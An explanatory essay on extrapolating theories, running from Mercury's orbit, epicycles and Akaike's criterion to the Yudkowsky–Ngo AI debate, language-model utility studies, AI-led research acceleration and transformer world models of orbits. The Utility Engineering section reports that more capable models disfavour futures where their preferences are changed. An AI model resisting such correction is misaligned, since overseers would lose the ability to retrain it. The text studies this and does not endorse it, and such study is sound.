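With no advance, γ is exactly −2. Mercury makes about 415 revolutions a century, so an advance of 43 arcseconds a century is 0.0000288 degrees per revolution, and the exponent becomes −2.00000016, the value Hall published in 1894. This exponent fits Mercury perfectly, but it would also turn the Moon's orbit by about 140 extra arcseconds a century, and astronomers soon saw that this contradicted the Moon's observed motion. Hugo von Seeliger then suggested that clouds of fine dust around the Sun caused Mercury's advance, an explanation that satisfied Newcomb.

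In November 1915 Albert Einstein derived the missing amount from general relativity, his new theory of gravity. For each revolution it gives an extra advance, in radians, of

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

where M is the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, a the planet's mean distance and e its eccentricity. Astronomers had already measured every one of these quantities, so there was nothing left to adjust. For Mercury the formula gives 43 arcseconds a century.

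I don't see how Le Verrier could have known better the second time, with Mercury. For both Uranus and Mercury, Newton's law and the known planets left a small part of the motion unexplained. Unseen matter in a suitable place would account for it, but a small change to the law might have done so too. As the physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906, a prediction follows from a law together with assumptions about what else is there, so a failed prediction does not show which of them is wrong. If anything, past experience favoured Vulcan, since the same argument had just led to Neptune. Only evidence of another kind, such as a search of the sky or the motion of the Moon, could separate the two cases, and even a search that found no planet would not rule out dust.

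### Epicycles and Akaike's criterion

Ancient astronomers had an even more flexible way to absorb a remainder. In Claudius Ptolemy's system, from the second century, a planet moves on a small circle, the *epicycle*, whose centre moves around a larger circle. The astronomer can choose the radius, speed and starting angle of each circle. Enough circles can imitate almost any repeating path as closely as one likes, so a good fit is weak evidence that the circles exist. Ptolemy used only a few, and his tables gave useful positions for centuries because the planets' motions do repeat. But his system was worse at distances. To get the Moon's direction right, he let its distance vary nearly twofold, which would make the Moon look almost twice as wide at some times as at others, and it plainly doesn't.

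Adjustable quantities also do harm by fitting noise. In *Simplicity in Model Selection*, the philosopher John Norton gives the example of a bus that arrives at 11:58, 12:04 and 12:02 on three successive days. The rule that it arrives at roughly twelve fits tolerably. Nobody would rely on the rule that it cycles through exactly those three times to predict the fourth day's arrival, even though that rule fits the data perfectly.

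The statistician Hirotugu Akaike worked out how large a correction this calls for. Let L be the probability that a model gives to the observed data once its k adjustable parameters have their best values. The model's score is then

log L − k

and the highest score wins. If a straight line with two parameters reaches a log L of −20, and a curve with six reaches −17.5, the scores are −22 and −23.5, so the line is the better bet despite its worse fit. The derivation contains no assumption that nature is simple. Each extra parameter lets the model follow the accidents of one particular sample, and on average this inflates log L by about as much as the penalty takes away.

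Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober brought this result to philosophers' attention in 1994. They hoped it would explain why simpler and more unified theories predict better, and they applied it to Copernicus's Sun-centred system. In Ptolemy's system, each planet has a circle whose motion is tied to the Sun's, and the astronomer has to set each circle separately. Copernicus explains all these circles by the Earth's own motion, so he needs fewer independent settings. Norton thinks Forster and Sober went too far. Akaike's correction deals with random noise and presupposes that the truth is among the hypotheses under test, but the choice between Copernicus and Ptolemy did not depend on noise.

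Akaike's score also has a more basic limit, which Forster himself accepts. It estimates only how well a model will do on a repetition of the same experiment. Myrvold and Harper illustrate this with 100 noisy points scattered around the bell-shaped curve 10·e^(−x²), with x between −1 and 1. A five-term sum of sine and cosine waves tends to fit these points well without following the noise. But the waves repeat every two units, so at x = 2 the fitted curve returns to its peak of about 10, while the true value is 0.18.

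Their other example uses the planets. Kepler's law, T = R^(3/2) in years and AU, has nothing left to adjust. The rival is a quartic, T = a + bR + cR² + dR³ + eR⁴, with five parameters for six planets. Because the planets also pull on each other, Kepler's law is only approximate, and with Myrvold and Harper's figures it misses Saturn's period by about six weeks. The best quartic misses none of the six periods by more than about half a day. For anyone who will only ever measure those six planets again, the quartic is the better instrument, and with precise enough measurements Akaike's penalty won't save Kepler. The two rules part company further out:

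| | Kepler's law | Quartic | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of Uranus (years) | 84 | about 170 | 84 |
| Period of Neptune (years) | 165 | about 1,060 | 165 |

### Which theories travel?

Philosophers have proposed several signs that a theory will hold beyond its first evidence. One is a small number of parameters, but comparing Bode's law with Newton's gives this little support. Bode's law has three constants and a special value for Mercury. Newton's law is short, but to use it an astronomer must supply a mass, a position and a velocity for every body, and may also add unseen bodies. An astronomer who chose between them in 1800 by counting adjustable quantities might well have preferred Bode's law.

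Novel prediction is a more plausible test. Imre Lakatos argued in 1970 that one should judge a whole series of theories by its record. The series is progressive if its changes lead to new predictions that observers then confirm, and degenerating if the changes only patch up failures. He imagined a physicist who explains a planet's unexpected orbit by an unseen planet, then by a cloud of dust, then by a magnetic field, and never doubts Newton. The real search for Vulcan went much the same way, and by 1908 it was degenerating by Lakatos's standard. But he conceded that a degenerating series can recover, so the verdict is reliable only in hindsight. Bode's law is also an awkward case for him, because it had two striking successes in a row, with Uranus and Ceres, before the third attempt failed.

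John Worrall, who studied under Lakatos, refined the idea of novelty. On his view, a fact supports a theory if nobody used it to build the theory, even if everybody already knew it. The drift of Uranus gives Le Verrier's orbit little support, since he fitted the orbit to it, but Galle's observation of the planet supports the orbit strongly. Mercury's 43 arcseconds support general relativity because they were not used to set any of its constants. Mercury is a slightly less clear case, though, because Einstein had hoped to explain the anomaly since 1907 and abandoned an earlier version of the theory partly because it gave only 18 arcseconds. Bode's two successes also count as support by Worrall's standard, since Titius could not have used either body.

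Bode's law had no mechanism. Nobody could say why the distances should double, or therefore when they might stop doubling. Yet Newton's theory of gravity also succeeded without one, while René Descartes had a more detailed theory in which a whirlpool of invisible fluid carries the planets round. The whirlpool explained why the planets all orbit in the same direction, but Halley's comet orbits in the opposite direction. Newton declined to say what causes gravity, but his theory specifies the pull at every point in space, whether or not a planet is there, and this is enough to give a definite prediction for any new body.

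Of the four tests, unification best separates Newton's law from Bode's. Newton's law covers falling stones, the Moon, the tides, comets and planets with one exponent, so observations of any of them could show it to be wrong. Bode's law covers only a list of distances. The same test ruled out Hall's exponent, which worked for Mercury but not for the Moon. Despite its breadth, though, Newton's law did not fully account for Mercury's orbit.

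In 1981, Larry Laudan listed once-successful theories that scientists now reject, including the caloric theory, which treated heat as a fluid, and the theory that light travels through a medium called the ether. He concluded that success is poor evidence of truth. The argument that today's successful theories will probably be rejected too is known as the *pessimistic induction*. Critics reply that many theories on Laudan's list never made a successful novel prediction, but Newton's theory made several and is still, strictly speaking, false.

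Worrall replied in 1989 that the mathematical structure of a successful theory often survives even when its picture of the world is abandoned. General relativity replaces Newton's force with curved space and time, but its equations reduce very nearly to his where gravity is weak and speeds are low. No later theory in astronomy reduces to Bode's law, 0.4 + 0.3 × 2^n, in this way.

For extrapolation, how a theory fails matters more than whether it is true. The error in Newton's law grows gradually with the ratio GM/(rc²), where M is the Sun's mass and r is the distance from the Sun. The ratio is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ at Mercury and about fifty times smaller at Uranus. Astronomers before Einstein worried about gravity at very large distances, where Newton's law held. They had no reason to calculate this ratio, which was largest for Mercury, a planet they had tracked since antiquity.

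## Recursive self-improvement and expected utility: a dispute over which abstractions to trust

Forecasters of advanced AI also extend simple principles far beyond the cases that suggested them, and they have fewer cases to work from than astronomers did. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, relies on two such principles. *Recursive self-improvement* means that an AI good enough at AI research designs a better successor, which designs a better one still. *Expected utility* is a theory of choice in which each outcome has a number, its utility, and the best plan is the one with the highest total after each utility is multiplied by the outcome's probability. For example, if staying dry is worth 10, getting soaked 0 and carrying an umbrella −2, then with a 30 per cent chance of rain, leaving the umbrella at home is worth 7 (0.7 × 10) and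 taking it is worth 8 (10 − 2).

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, published a series of chat logs from late 2021 in which he defended these ideas. On 14 September, he and Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, argued about how far to trust them. Ngo mainly questioned what Yudkowsky calls *consequentialism*, a looser concept related to expected utility. It covers any process that searches through possible futures and selects actions that lead to the ones it scores highly. Yudkowsky expects every sufficiently powerful AI to work this way and to be very dangerous by default.

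### A correct argument about the wrong subject

In 2008 Yudkowsky had debated the economist Robin Hanson, who doubted that AI would improve quickly. Yudkowsky's strongest argument for rapid progress was recursive self-improvement. Rapid progress then came by a duller route, deep learning, in which people designed the networks and trained them with more and more computing power. Ngo's argument from this runs as follows:

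1. Recursive self-improvement was a powerful abstraction, and Yudkowsky gave it a central place in his picture of AI.
2. AI became powerful without it.
3. The mess of the real world pushes events in a predictable direction, away from what a high-level abstraction describes.
4. Consequentialism is an abstraction of the same sort, so it deserves less confidence too.

Yudkowsky rejected the third step. He said good abstractions still apply in a messy world, with some mess around them. He compared his mistake to that of a start-up that worries about serving a million users and then fails because it can't hire enough programmers to write the app. The founders' theory of serving a million users may be sound, but they never get to use it. Likewise, he said, deep learning was a way to get powerful AI without self-improvement. It didn't refute his argument about self-improvement, which was correct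 but about the wrong subject.

Ngo answered that the old argument relied on the hidden premise that nothing else would break the abstraction or make it much less relevant. Once we add that premise, the argument is about the right subject but is incorrect. Yudkowsky agreed and said that people should learn to state such premises aloud.

Yudkowsky and Ngo hardly disagreed about the logic. Yudkowsky was defending the conditional claim that an AI that can redesign itself will race ahead, which deep learning barely tests. Ngo was attacking the confidence people had placed in the forecast that self-improvement is what will make AI powerful. The conditional can be true and the forecast still wrong if something else makes AI powerful first. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of the conditional, but sees only a 50 per cent chance that nothing else gets there first, should give the forecast about 45 per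 cent if they treat the two as independent.

Ngo then applied the point to consequentialism, arguing that the claim that powerful AI will be a dangerous planner needs the same kind of premise, and that the chance of another surprising revolution weakens it even if nobody can say what the revolution will be. Yudkowsky accepted that another surprise was quite possible. He objected to expecting a helpful one, which he compared to hoping for a lottery win because the first ball matches. His objection seems right about safety, since the last surprise brought powerful AI sooner, but it doesn't answer Ngo's narrower point about how confident to be.

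Yudkowsky also objected that Ngo had misread the 2008 argument. He said he had always meant self-improvement to explain how an already capable AI could go much further, not how AI would reach human level. Elsewhere he has admitted that he once thought self-improvement was necessary to reach human level, so his old claim was probably broader than he remembered, but the narrower claim is still the one worth testing.

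### From the savanna to the Moon

Evolution shaped human planning for an environment very different from ours. Ngo thought that it still works today only because people can reflect on their own planning, or because the two environments share strong similarities. Yudkowsky flatly disagreed. He argued that the pattern that makes human planning work is much smaller and simpler than the brain itself, and that such a simple pattern can carry over even where the similarities are weak, which is how creatures trained to run around the savanna could also go to the Moon.

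This resembles the argument for sparse rules in the case of the red pixel, but the Moon landing is a less pure case of OOD generalisation than Yudkowsky's version suggests. Apollo's engineers had spent years studying physics and rocketry, and they built on centuries of other people's results. Much of what humans needed to get from the savanna to the Moon therefore came from further learning. Evolution supplied a general ability to learn and plan, and that ability did transfer, though in only one species, which we picked out afterwards because it succeeded.

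The goals behind the planning transferred less well. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, and those descendants now use the same planning ability to avoid pregnancy. If AI training has a similar result, skill at planning will carry over to new situations more readily than the aims the trainers intended. Yudkowsky discussed this worry with another researcher, Rohin Shah, later in MIRI's series.

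### Does a deep theory owe new predictions?

The usual argument for expected utility is that people who violate it can be led to lose money for nothing. Suppose someone prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple, and will pay a penny for each swap to a preferred fruit. After three swaps they have the fruit they started with and have lost three pence. This is called a *money pump*, and Yudkowsky told Ngo that the best way to understand utility was to work through a few dozen of them.

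Ngo asked what the theory had successfully predicted. Yudkowsky answered that people want some things more than others, and that if a regulation stops them making money in one way, they look for another. Ngo thought these examples were too obvious to count for much. Clever people have often overestimated how well an elegant theory fits data they already had, and advance predictions are the main protection against this.

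Yudkowsky replied with an example from evolutionary psychology, which explains human desires by their effects on reproduction. It implies that people will enjoy sex. He thought a sceptic who dismissed this as common sense had forgotten how different the world could have been, since without evolution there would be no reason why organisms shouldn't crave rolling down hills instead. Ngo accepted the example, but replied that the theory of evolution had also yielded novel predictions, and that people misapply evolutionary psychology so often that their claims are hard to judge without such predictions.

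When Yudkowsky asked what probability theory had ever predicted, Ngo cited applications of the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent quantities follows a bell curve. Yudkowsky replied that he could then claim every algorithm that uses expected utility as a success for his theory, which seemed to him too easy. He conceded that the evidence for thermodynamics was better. If he had evidence of that quality, he said, he would just say that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine, and there would be no debate. But he said general intelligence offers only two major cases, natural selection and human beings, and one has to reason from them as well as one can, just as a person lost in a forest without a map still has to guess which way is north. Ngo thought that having only two cases made the lack of successful predictions about them more worrying.

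Both men treated two claims about expected utility as one. The money pump argument is mathematics, like the central limit theorem, and needs no experiment, but the claim that enough training will produce a mind that plans by maximising expected utility is empirical. The argument shows that an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose out, but training will remove the inconsistency only if such losses occur during training and are penalised. Physicists can dismiss perpetual motion machines because a vast number of engines have obeyed the laws of thermodynamics, but nobody has comparable experience of minds.

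The theory also rules out no behaviour until somebody specifies what the utilities are assigned to. If whatever an agent does has a utility of 1 and everything else has a utility of 0, then any behaviour maximises utility. Ngo had raised this question earlier in the conversation and was given homework rather than an answer.

Yudkowsky made one prediction that others could check. He said that a large network trained until it solves many novel problems will tend to put weights on outcomes and on possible futures, and roughly multiply the two to divide limited resources between conflicting plans.

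### Coherent preferences in language models

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) tested much of this on 23 language models. It used 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, for instance that the model receives a pet parrot or that AIs gain the right to own property. A model saw two descriptions and had to choose between them by answering "A" or "B". The researchers repeated each question with the order reversed, which gave a probability of choosing one outcome over the other. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they asked only about the pairs likely to be most informative.

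They then looked for utilities that would reproduce the choices. Each outcome gets an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for wavering, and

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ is the area under the standard bell curve up to the given point. If x is one unit better than y and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x 84 per cent of the time. Utilities of this kind predicted choices left out of the fit more accurately in more capable models. The improvement was steady, so although the paper calls these value systems emergent, the fit itself did not jump.

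Preference cycles, like the one with the three fruits, became rarer. If a model settled each pair by an independent coin toss, a quarter of all triples would form a cycle. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent did.

The test closest to Yudkowsky's prediction used lotteries, such as a 50 per cent chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. In expected utility theory, a lottery's utility is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. The gap between a lottery's measured utility and this average was smaller in models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The same was true when the models had to supply the probabilities themselves, as when they compared a Democratic victory in the 2028 US election with victories by particular candidates. The utilities of the ordinary outcomes did not come from choices about lotteries, so this result does more than restate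 the fit.

Mazeika and colleagues also built 20 scenarios, each with two starting situations that had different chances of leading to a good rather than a bad ending, say 70 per cent and 20 per cent. More capable models increasingly valued the starting situations according to where they led. The effect disappeared when the probabilities were unrealistic. The researchers then asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

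A sceptic could first object to the forced choice, because a model that always answers "A" scores 50 per cent on every pair once the researchers average over both orders, which looks just like indifference. A more serious difficulty is that language models learn from human writing, and people mostly write as if they prefer more money to less and health to illness. A model could pick up a consistent ranking by imitation, with no pressure to plan. The study provides some support for this, since the utilities of different models grew more alike as the models improved, and the researchers suspect overlapping pretraining data. Yudkowsky's theory and simple imitation both predict coherent answers here, so we can't use the answers to decide between them.

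One result goes against the theory. The models chose between $1,000 now and a larger sum up to five years later. An agent with consistent plans should discount *exponentially*, by the same percentage for each month of delay. GPT-4o discounted *hyperbolically*, as people tend to. In larger models the hyperbolic curve fitted better and the exponential one worse, so in this respect they were less like ideal planners than smaller models were. Suppose a chooser divides any sum by 1 + 0.1t, where t is the delay in months. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,500 in ten months, which it values at only $750. If both payments are put off by another 30 months, it prefers the larger sum, which it values at $300 against $250 for the smaller one. Such a chooser would pay to switch to the larger sum while both payments are far off, then pay again to switch back when the smaller one is due, which is a money pump.

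The study therefore gives fairly good support to the first half of Yudkowsky's prediction, the weighing of outcomes and probabilities. It didn't test whether models divide limited resources between conflicting plans, and with 60 per cent agreement on open questions, the utilities leave a good deal of behaviour unexplained. More capable models also gave lower utility to futures in which their preferences had changed, the pattern that worries Yudkowsky, though the paper found no sign that current models actively resist such changes.

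### How much AI research AI does

In 2021 nobody could test the narrower claim about self-improvement, because people still did nearly all AI research. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, estimated that Anthropic's Claude models led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

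Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains that "led" here means AL4 on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5. Anthropic drew the estimate from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company concedes there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky.

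The share of work that AI leads also doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If 26 per cent of a project's hours dropped to zero and the rest stayed the same, the project would go only 1.35 times as fast. But AI can also speed up the other 74 per cent without leading any of it.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining the speed of Anthropic's progress. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI but called this figure very uncertain. On a simple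 reading, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. Anthropic staff guessed that the newest model made them 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

The benchmarks may exaggerate the gain because they cover tasks that are easy to check. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't examine the case closely.

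These findings partly support each side. AI now speeds up AI development, as Yudkowsky expected of systems that were already capable. But it does so mostly by assisting human researchers, and it became capable enough to do this only after advances in deep learning. Nate Soares of MIRI, who moderated the 2021 debate, suggested that Ngo's hopes rested on a long stage between shallow pattern-matchers and dangerous planners, during which people could study AI and learn to control it. Yudkowsky didn't expect such a stage but said his view allowed for one. Claude's supervised research looks rather like the start of one, although a rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months gives little reason to think the stage will be long.

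Few people foresaw the size of the speed-up in AI R&D. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. He adds that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

Whether self-improvement accelerates depends on how much each generation of models speeds up research and how much more research the next one requires. Suppose that one generation takes a year to develop, that each generation doubles the speed of research, and that each successor requires 1.5 times as much research as the one before. The next two generations then take 9 months and 6.75 months, and even an endless series would fit into four years. If each successor instead requires three times as much research, the next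 two take 18 and 27 months, even though AI speeds up research by the same amount. METR saw no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months, but it had no confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment.

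## A transformer trained on planetary orbits

Yudkowsky and Ngo could not agree on how to check whether training produces a general method of planning. A simpler question is whether a network that learns to predict its data also learns the rule that produced them. Planets make a good test case because astronomers already know the rule. Kepler's ellipses describe each planet's path, and Newton's law of gravitation gives the force that produces it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to predict orbits and tested whether it had learned Newton's law.

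They use *world model* to mean an account of the quantities that govern the data. The *state* is the values of those quantities at a given moment. For orbits, the state is the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which determine all later motion under Newton's laws.

### Ten million solar systems

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems. Each had a star of 0.5 to 5 solar masses and up to ten planets, at distances of up to 42 AU. They recorded the planets' positions weekly in half of the systems and every six months in the others. To turn positions into tokens, they divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins between −50 and 50 AU, each about 0.014 AU wide. The transformer had 109 million parameters and learned from 20 billion tokens to predict the next position, much as a language model predicts the next word.

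On new solar systems, the transformer's predictions had an R² above 0.9999. R² is the share of the variation in a quantity that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Guessing that a planet stays where it is gave a squared error about 6,000 times as large as the transformer's one step ahead, and about 1,000 times as large 100 steps ahead.

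The simulation left out the small gravitational pulls between planets, so every orbit was an exact ellipse. The data therefore contained nothing like the delay that Jupiter and Saturn caused in the return of Halley's comet. A network could have predicted the simulated orbits perfectly using only Kepler's laws.

### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues test which rule a network has learned by looking at how it extrapolates from a few examples of a new task, a method they call an *inductive bias probe*. If the network organises its inputs by their true state, it should treat two inputs in the same state alike, whatever the new task is.

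The simplest case is a frog on a row of lily pads, a comparison that Vafa uses in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* The frog calls out "left", "right" or "stay" as it moves. A network receives only the calls and learns to predict the next one. The state is the pad where the frog is sitting. The probe then works as follows:

1. Toss a coin for each pad to label it 0 or 1.
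2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 sequences of calls, each with the label of the pad where it ends.
3. Use this copy to predict the labels of other sequences.
4. Repeat with new labels and a new copy, 100 times in all.
5. Compare the predictions for pairs of sequences. Two sequences that end on the same pad should always get the same label, and two that end on different pads should get different labels about half the time.

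Networks did well with two or three pads and worse with more. With five pads, the transformer's top prediction was always a legal call. But it scored only 0.48 for treating sequences that ended on the same pad alike, where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

Orbits need a different version of the test, because two solar systems are never in exactly the same state. Each of the 100 tasks was to predict a random weighted sum of the numbers in the state. Vafa and colleagues compared the transformer with an *oracle*, a simple model that received the true state and learned the same tasks. If the oracle gave two inputs similar answers across the tasks, the transformer should have done so too. Instead, it often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in very similar states.

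### Five laws of gravity

A random weighted sum has no physical meaning, so Vafa and colleagues also tested how well the transformer could predict force. They fine-tuned it on the eight planets of our solar system, giving it the true force at 1 per cent of the points, and had it predict the force everywhere else. The predictions were poor. The force vectors should have pointed at the Sun and grown longer as the planet approached it.

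Next they fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force, using about 10,000 systems with one planet each. They passed the predictions to a *symbolic regression* program, together with the true masses and distances. Such a program searches through combinations of simple operations, here sums, products, reciprocals, sines, cosines and exponentials, for a short formula that fits. They repeated this for five samples of systems, which they call galaxies. The right answer was F ∝ m₁m₂/r². For the second galaxy the program returned

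F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁))

This formula contains neither the distance nor the second mass. Its value always lies between 0.54 and 1, so the strongest possible force is less than twice the weakest. Under Newton's law, moving a planet from 1 AU to 10 AU makes the pull 100 times weaker. The other four galaxies each produced a different formula, including F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

For comparison, Vafa and colleagues used a model that received the true state and averaged the forces in the two most similar labelled cases. It had no knowledge of physics, but symbolic regression on its predictions recovered Newton's law for all five galaxies. The labelled examples and the search method were therefore good enough for this.

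Symbolic regression always returns some formula, so the five unrelated formulas don't show that the transformer had stored five strange laws. We would expect the same result if its predictions followed no formula at all. The comparison was also somewhat uneven, because the other model received the masses directly, while the transformer could barely infer a planet's mass from its positions, since that mass hardly affects its path. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two labelled points from every test system in the fine-tuning data. The missing masses can't explain the inaccurate force arrows, because the direction of the force doesn't depend on mass and the researchers had rescaled the arrows' lengths for each orbit. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, both of which move noticeably. Symbolic regression on its predictions gave F ∝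 m₁/e^r, which is also wrong.

Our solar system lies within the training distribution, so the model failed on a new question about familiar orbits. The failure was not apparent from the R² of 0.9999.

### Legal moves in Othello

Vafa and colleagues found a clue to what such networks learn instead when they studied Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing discs on 64 squares. They gave the transformer only the lists of moves from 20 million games, and its top prediction for the next move was legal 99.9 per cent of the time. But two different positions can allow the same moves, so a network that only has to predict a legal move can often do so without distinguishing between them.

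On the probe, the transformer scored 0.63 for telling two boards apart when their legal moves differed, but 0.46 when the legal moves were the same. The researchers also fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the whole board. Many reconstructions had wrong squares but still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board.

The transformer had nevertheless learned a good deal about the board from predicting moves. After fine-tuning, it identified which player had more discs with 95.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 75.4 per cent for the same kind of network without the earlier training.

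Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, confirmed that a network also encodes squares that don't affect the next move, though less reliably, and explained why. The error on the next move doesn't train the network to encode these squares, but two other influences do. First, such a square may matter several moves later, and training also adjusts the network to store information that later predictions will need. Second, a transformer uses the same parameters at every position in the sequence, so whatever it learns to compute for one move it tends to compute for all of them.

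Other researchers read the board with a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers that they fit to a quantity of interest. In *From States to Dynamics* (2026), such a probe identified the contents of a square with 99.4 per cent accuracy. This need not contradict Vafa and colleagues, because if the errors were independent, about a third of all boards would still contain at least one wrong square. A network may also store information that it hardly uses. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026), the board probe and the prediction of the next move relied on almost separate parts of the network's internal numbers.

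### Why the force was missing

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the orbit transformer had failed. The first problem they found was with the bins. The transformer represents each bin by a list of 768 numbers, which are random at the start of training. Neighbouring bins such as 3,500 and 3,501 therefore start out as unrelated as bins 1 and 7,000, and the network has to learn their order from data. When Liu and colleagues applied a linear probe to the network that Vafa's team had released, they recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. The recovered coordinates of a circular orbit formed four blurred clouds. A network can't compute a force that depends on 1/r² without accurate distances.

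They studied the problem further with simple waves in one dimension. With V bins and D training tokens, the error in the network's map of space was roughly

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins therefore required about 2.2 times as much data to produce an equally good map. With 7,000 bins, adding more data eventually helped less, but reducing the number of bins to 128 made the map much better.

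Their first change was to drop the bins and give the network plain coordinates, so that nearby positions had similar numbers from the start. But when the network then forecast many steps ahead from its own predictions, small errors grew until the planet fell into the star or flew off to infinity. Vafa and colleagues had also tried plain coordinates and found that bins worked better.

To deal with this, Liu and colleagues made a second change. During training, they added random noise to the past positions but kept the correct next position as the target, so the network learned to compensate for errors in its input. With a suitable amount of noise, plain coordinates gave better forecasts than bins at every training set size. Without noise, bins could give better forecasts when there was plenty of data, which may explain the earlier result.

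Even so, the network didn't encode the force accurately. The third change was to shorten the context, the number of past positions available for each prediction, from 100 to 2. Newton's laws need no more than that. For a short time step Δt, and with positions measured from the star,

r(next) ≈ 2·r(now) − r(before) − GM · r(now) / |r(now)|³ · Δt²

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the star. A network with only the last two positions has no long stretch of curve to continue, but it can learn this calculation. Liu and colleagues then used linear probes to look for the force and for the quantities that fix the shape and orientation of the ellipse:

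| Context | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network encoded Kepler's description when its context was long and Newton's when it was short. Contexts of intermediate length gave intermediate results. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) found Kepler's law relating period to distance in a different kind of network, trained on simulated orbits without any physical labels. The frequencies inside that network varied as the orbit's size to the power −1.4991, close to the exponent of −1.5 in Kepler's law.

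Liu's blog post *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* argues that Vafa's transformer therefore does have a world model, namely Kepler's. People can predict the flight of a ball without solving Newton's equations, and when there is only one task, several world models may perform it equally well. The general point seems right, but the post overstates what Vafa's transformer learned. The clean ellipses appeared in Liu's networks, after the first two changes, whereas Vafa's had a poor map of space.

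The short context may not fix Vafa's transformer either. Liu and colleagues gave every star the same mass, so the current position was enough to determine the pull. In Vafa's data the star's mass varied tenfold, so a network would need at least three positions to infer how sharply the path bends and therefore how strongly the star pulls.

### The more accurate network

The networks with long contexts forecast orbits more accurately, especially many steps ahead. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noise. Suppose a planet moves at speed 1 on a circle of radius 1, and the network receives its position every 0.2 units of time. If two successive positions are each wrong by 0.01 in opposite directions, the calculated speed is off by 0.02/0.2 = 0.1, or 10 per cent. Fitting an ellipse to 100 positions averages out most of this error.

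Anyone who picked between these networks by their accuracy on familiar orbits would therefore pick the one that fits ellipses. The quartic formula for the planets' periods was likewise more accurate than Kepler's law on familiar data, but it failed farther out. Liu and colleagues obtained the force only because they knew what they were looking for and accepted less accurate forecasts.

They compared the networks only on ellipses of the kind used in training, so they did not test whether the network that computes forces copes better with unfamiliar situations. They speculate that such a network would also work far outside its training data and that one that fits ellipses would not. This is plausible for a planet with two suns, whose path is not an ellipse, but the network that computes forces has learned the pull of a single star at a fixed place, and nothing in the experiment suggests that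 it could add the pull of a second. On ellipses of unfamiliar size or shape, the network that fits ellipses might even do better. Liu also suggests in the blog post that training on more varied motion, including chaotic motion, would favour Newton's laws, but the experiments did not cover this.

*Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026) did compare context lengths outside the training range. It tested transformers on simple formulas that turn one number into the next and become chaotic as a parameter changes. The error on parameter values absent from training was two to five times as large with a context of 255 numbers as with a context of 1 or 4. That agrees with Liu's expectation, but the networks with the longest context also did badly inside the training range, so context length may not be the reason.

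Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, tested transformers on changed orbits. Their basic network was almost the same size as Vafa's and also used bins. They fine-tuned it on 25 labelled points per orbit to predict forces, then tested it on changed orbits without further training. Another version measured positions relative to the star and had an extra training goal that tied changes in its internal numbers to each body's movement. The scores are the average cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces, so 1 means perfect alignment and 0 corresponds to a right angle.

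| Orbits | Basic network | With added structure |
|---|---|---|
| As in fine-tuning | 0.337 | 0.544 |
| Eccentricity changed to 0.45 | 0.308 | 0.508 |
| Star twice as heavy | 0.271 | 0.413 |

The basic network's low scores agree with Vafa's finding. The added structure helps, and most of its advantage remains after the changes. These tests are modest, though, because an eccentricity of 0.45 is within the training range and the direction of the force at a given position doesn't depend on the star's mass. Each score also comes from a single pretraining run.

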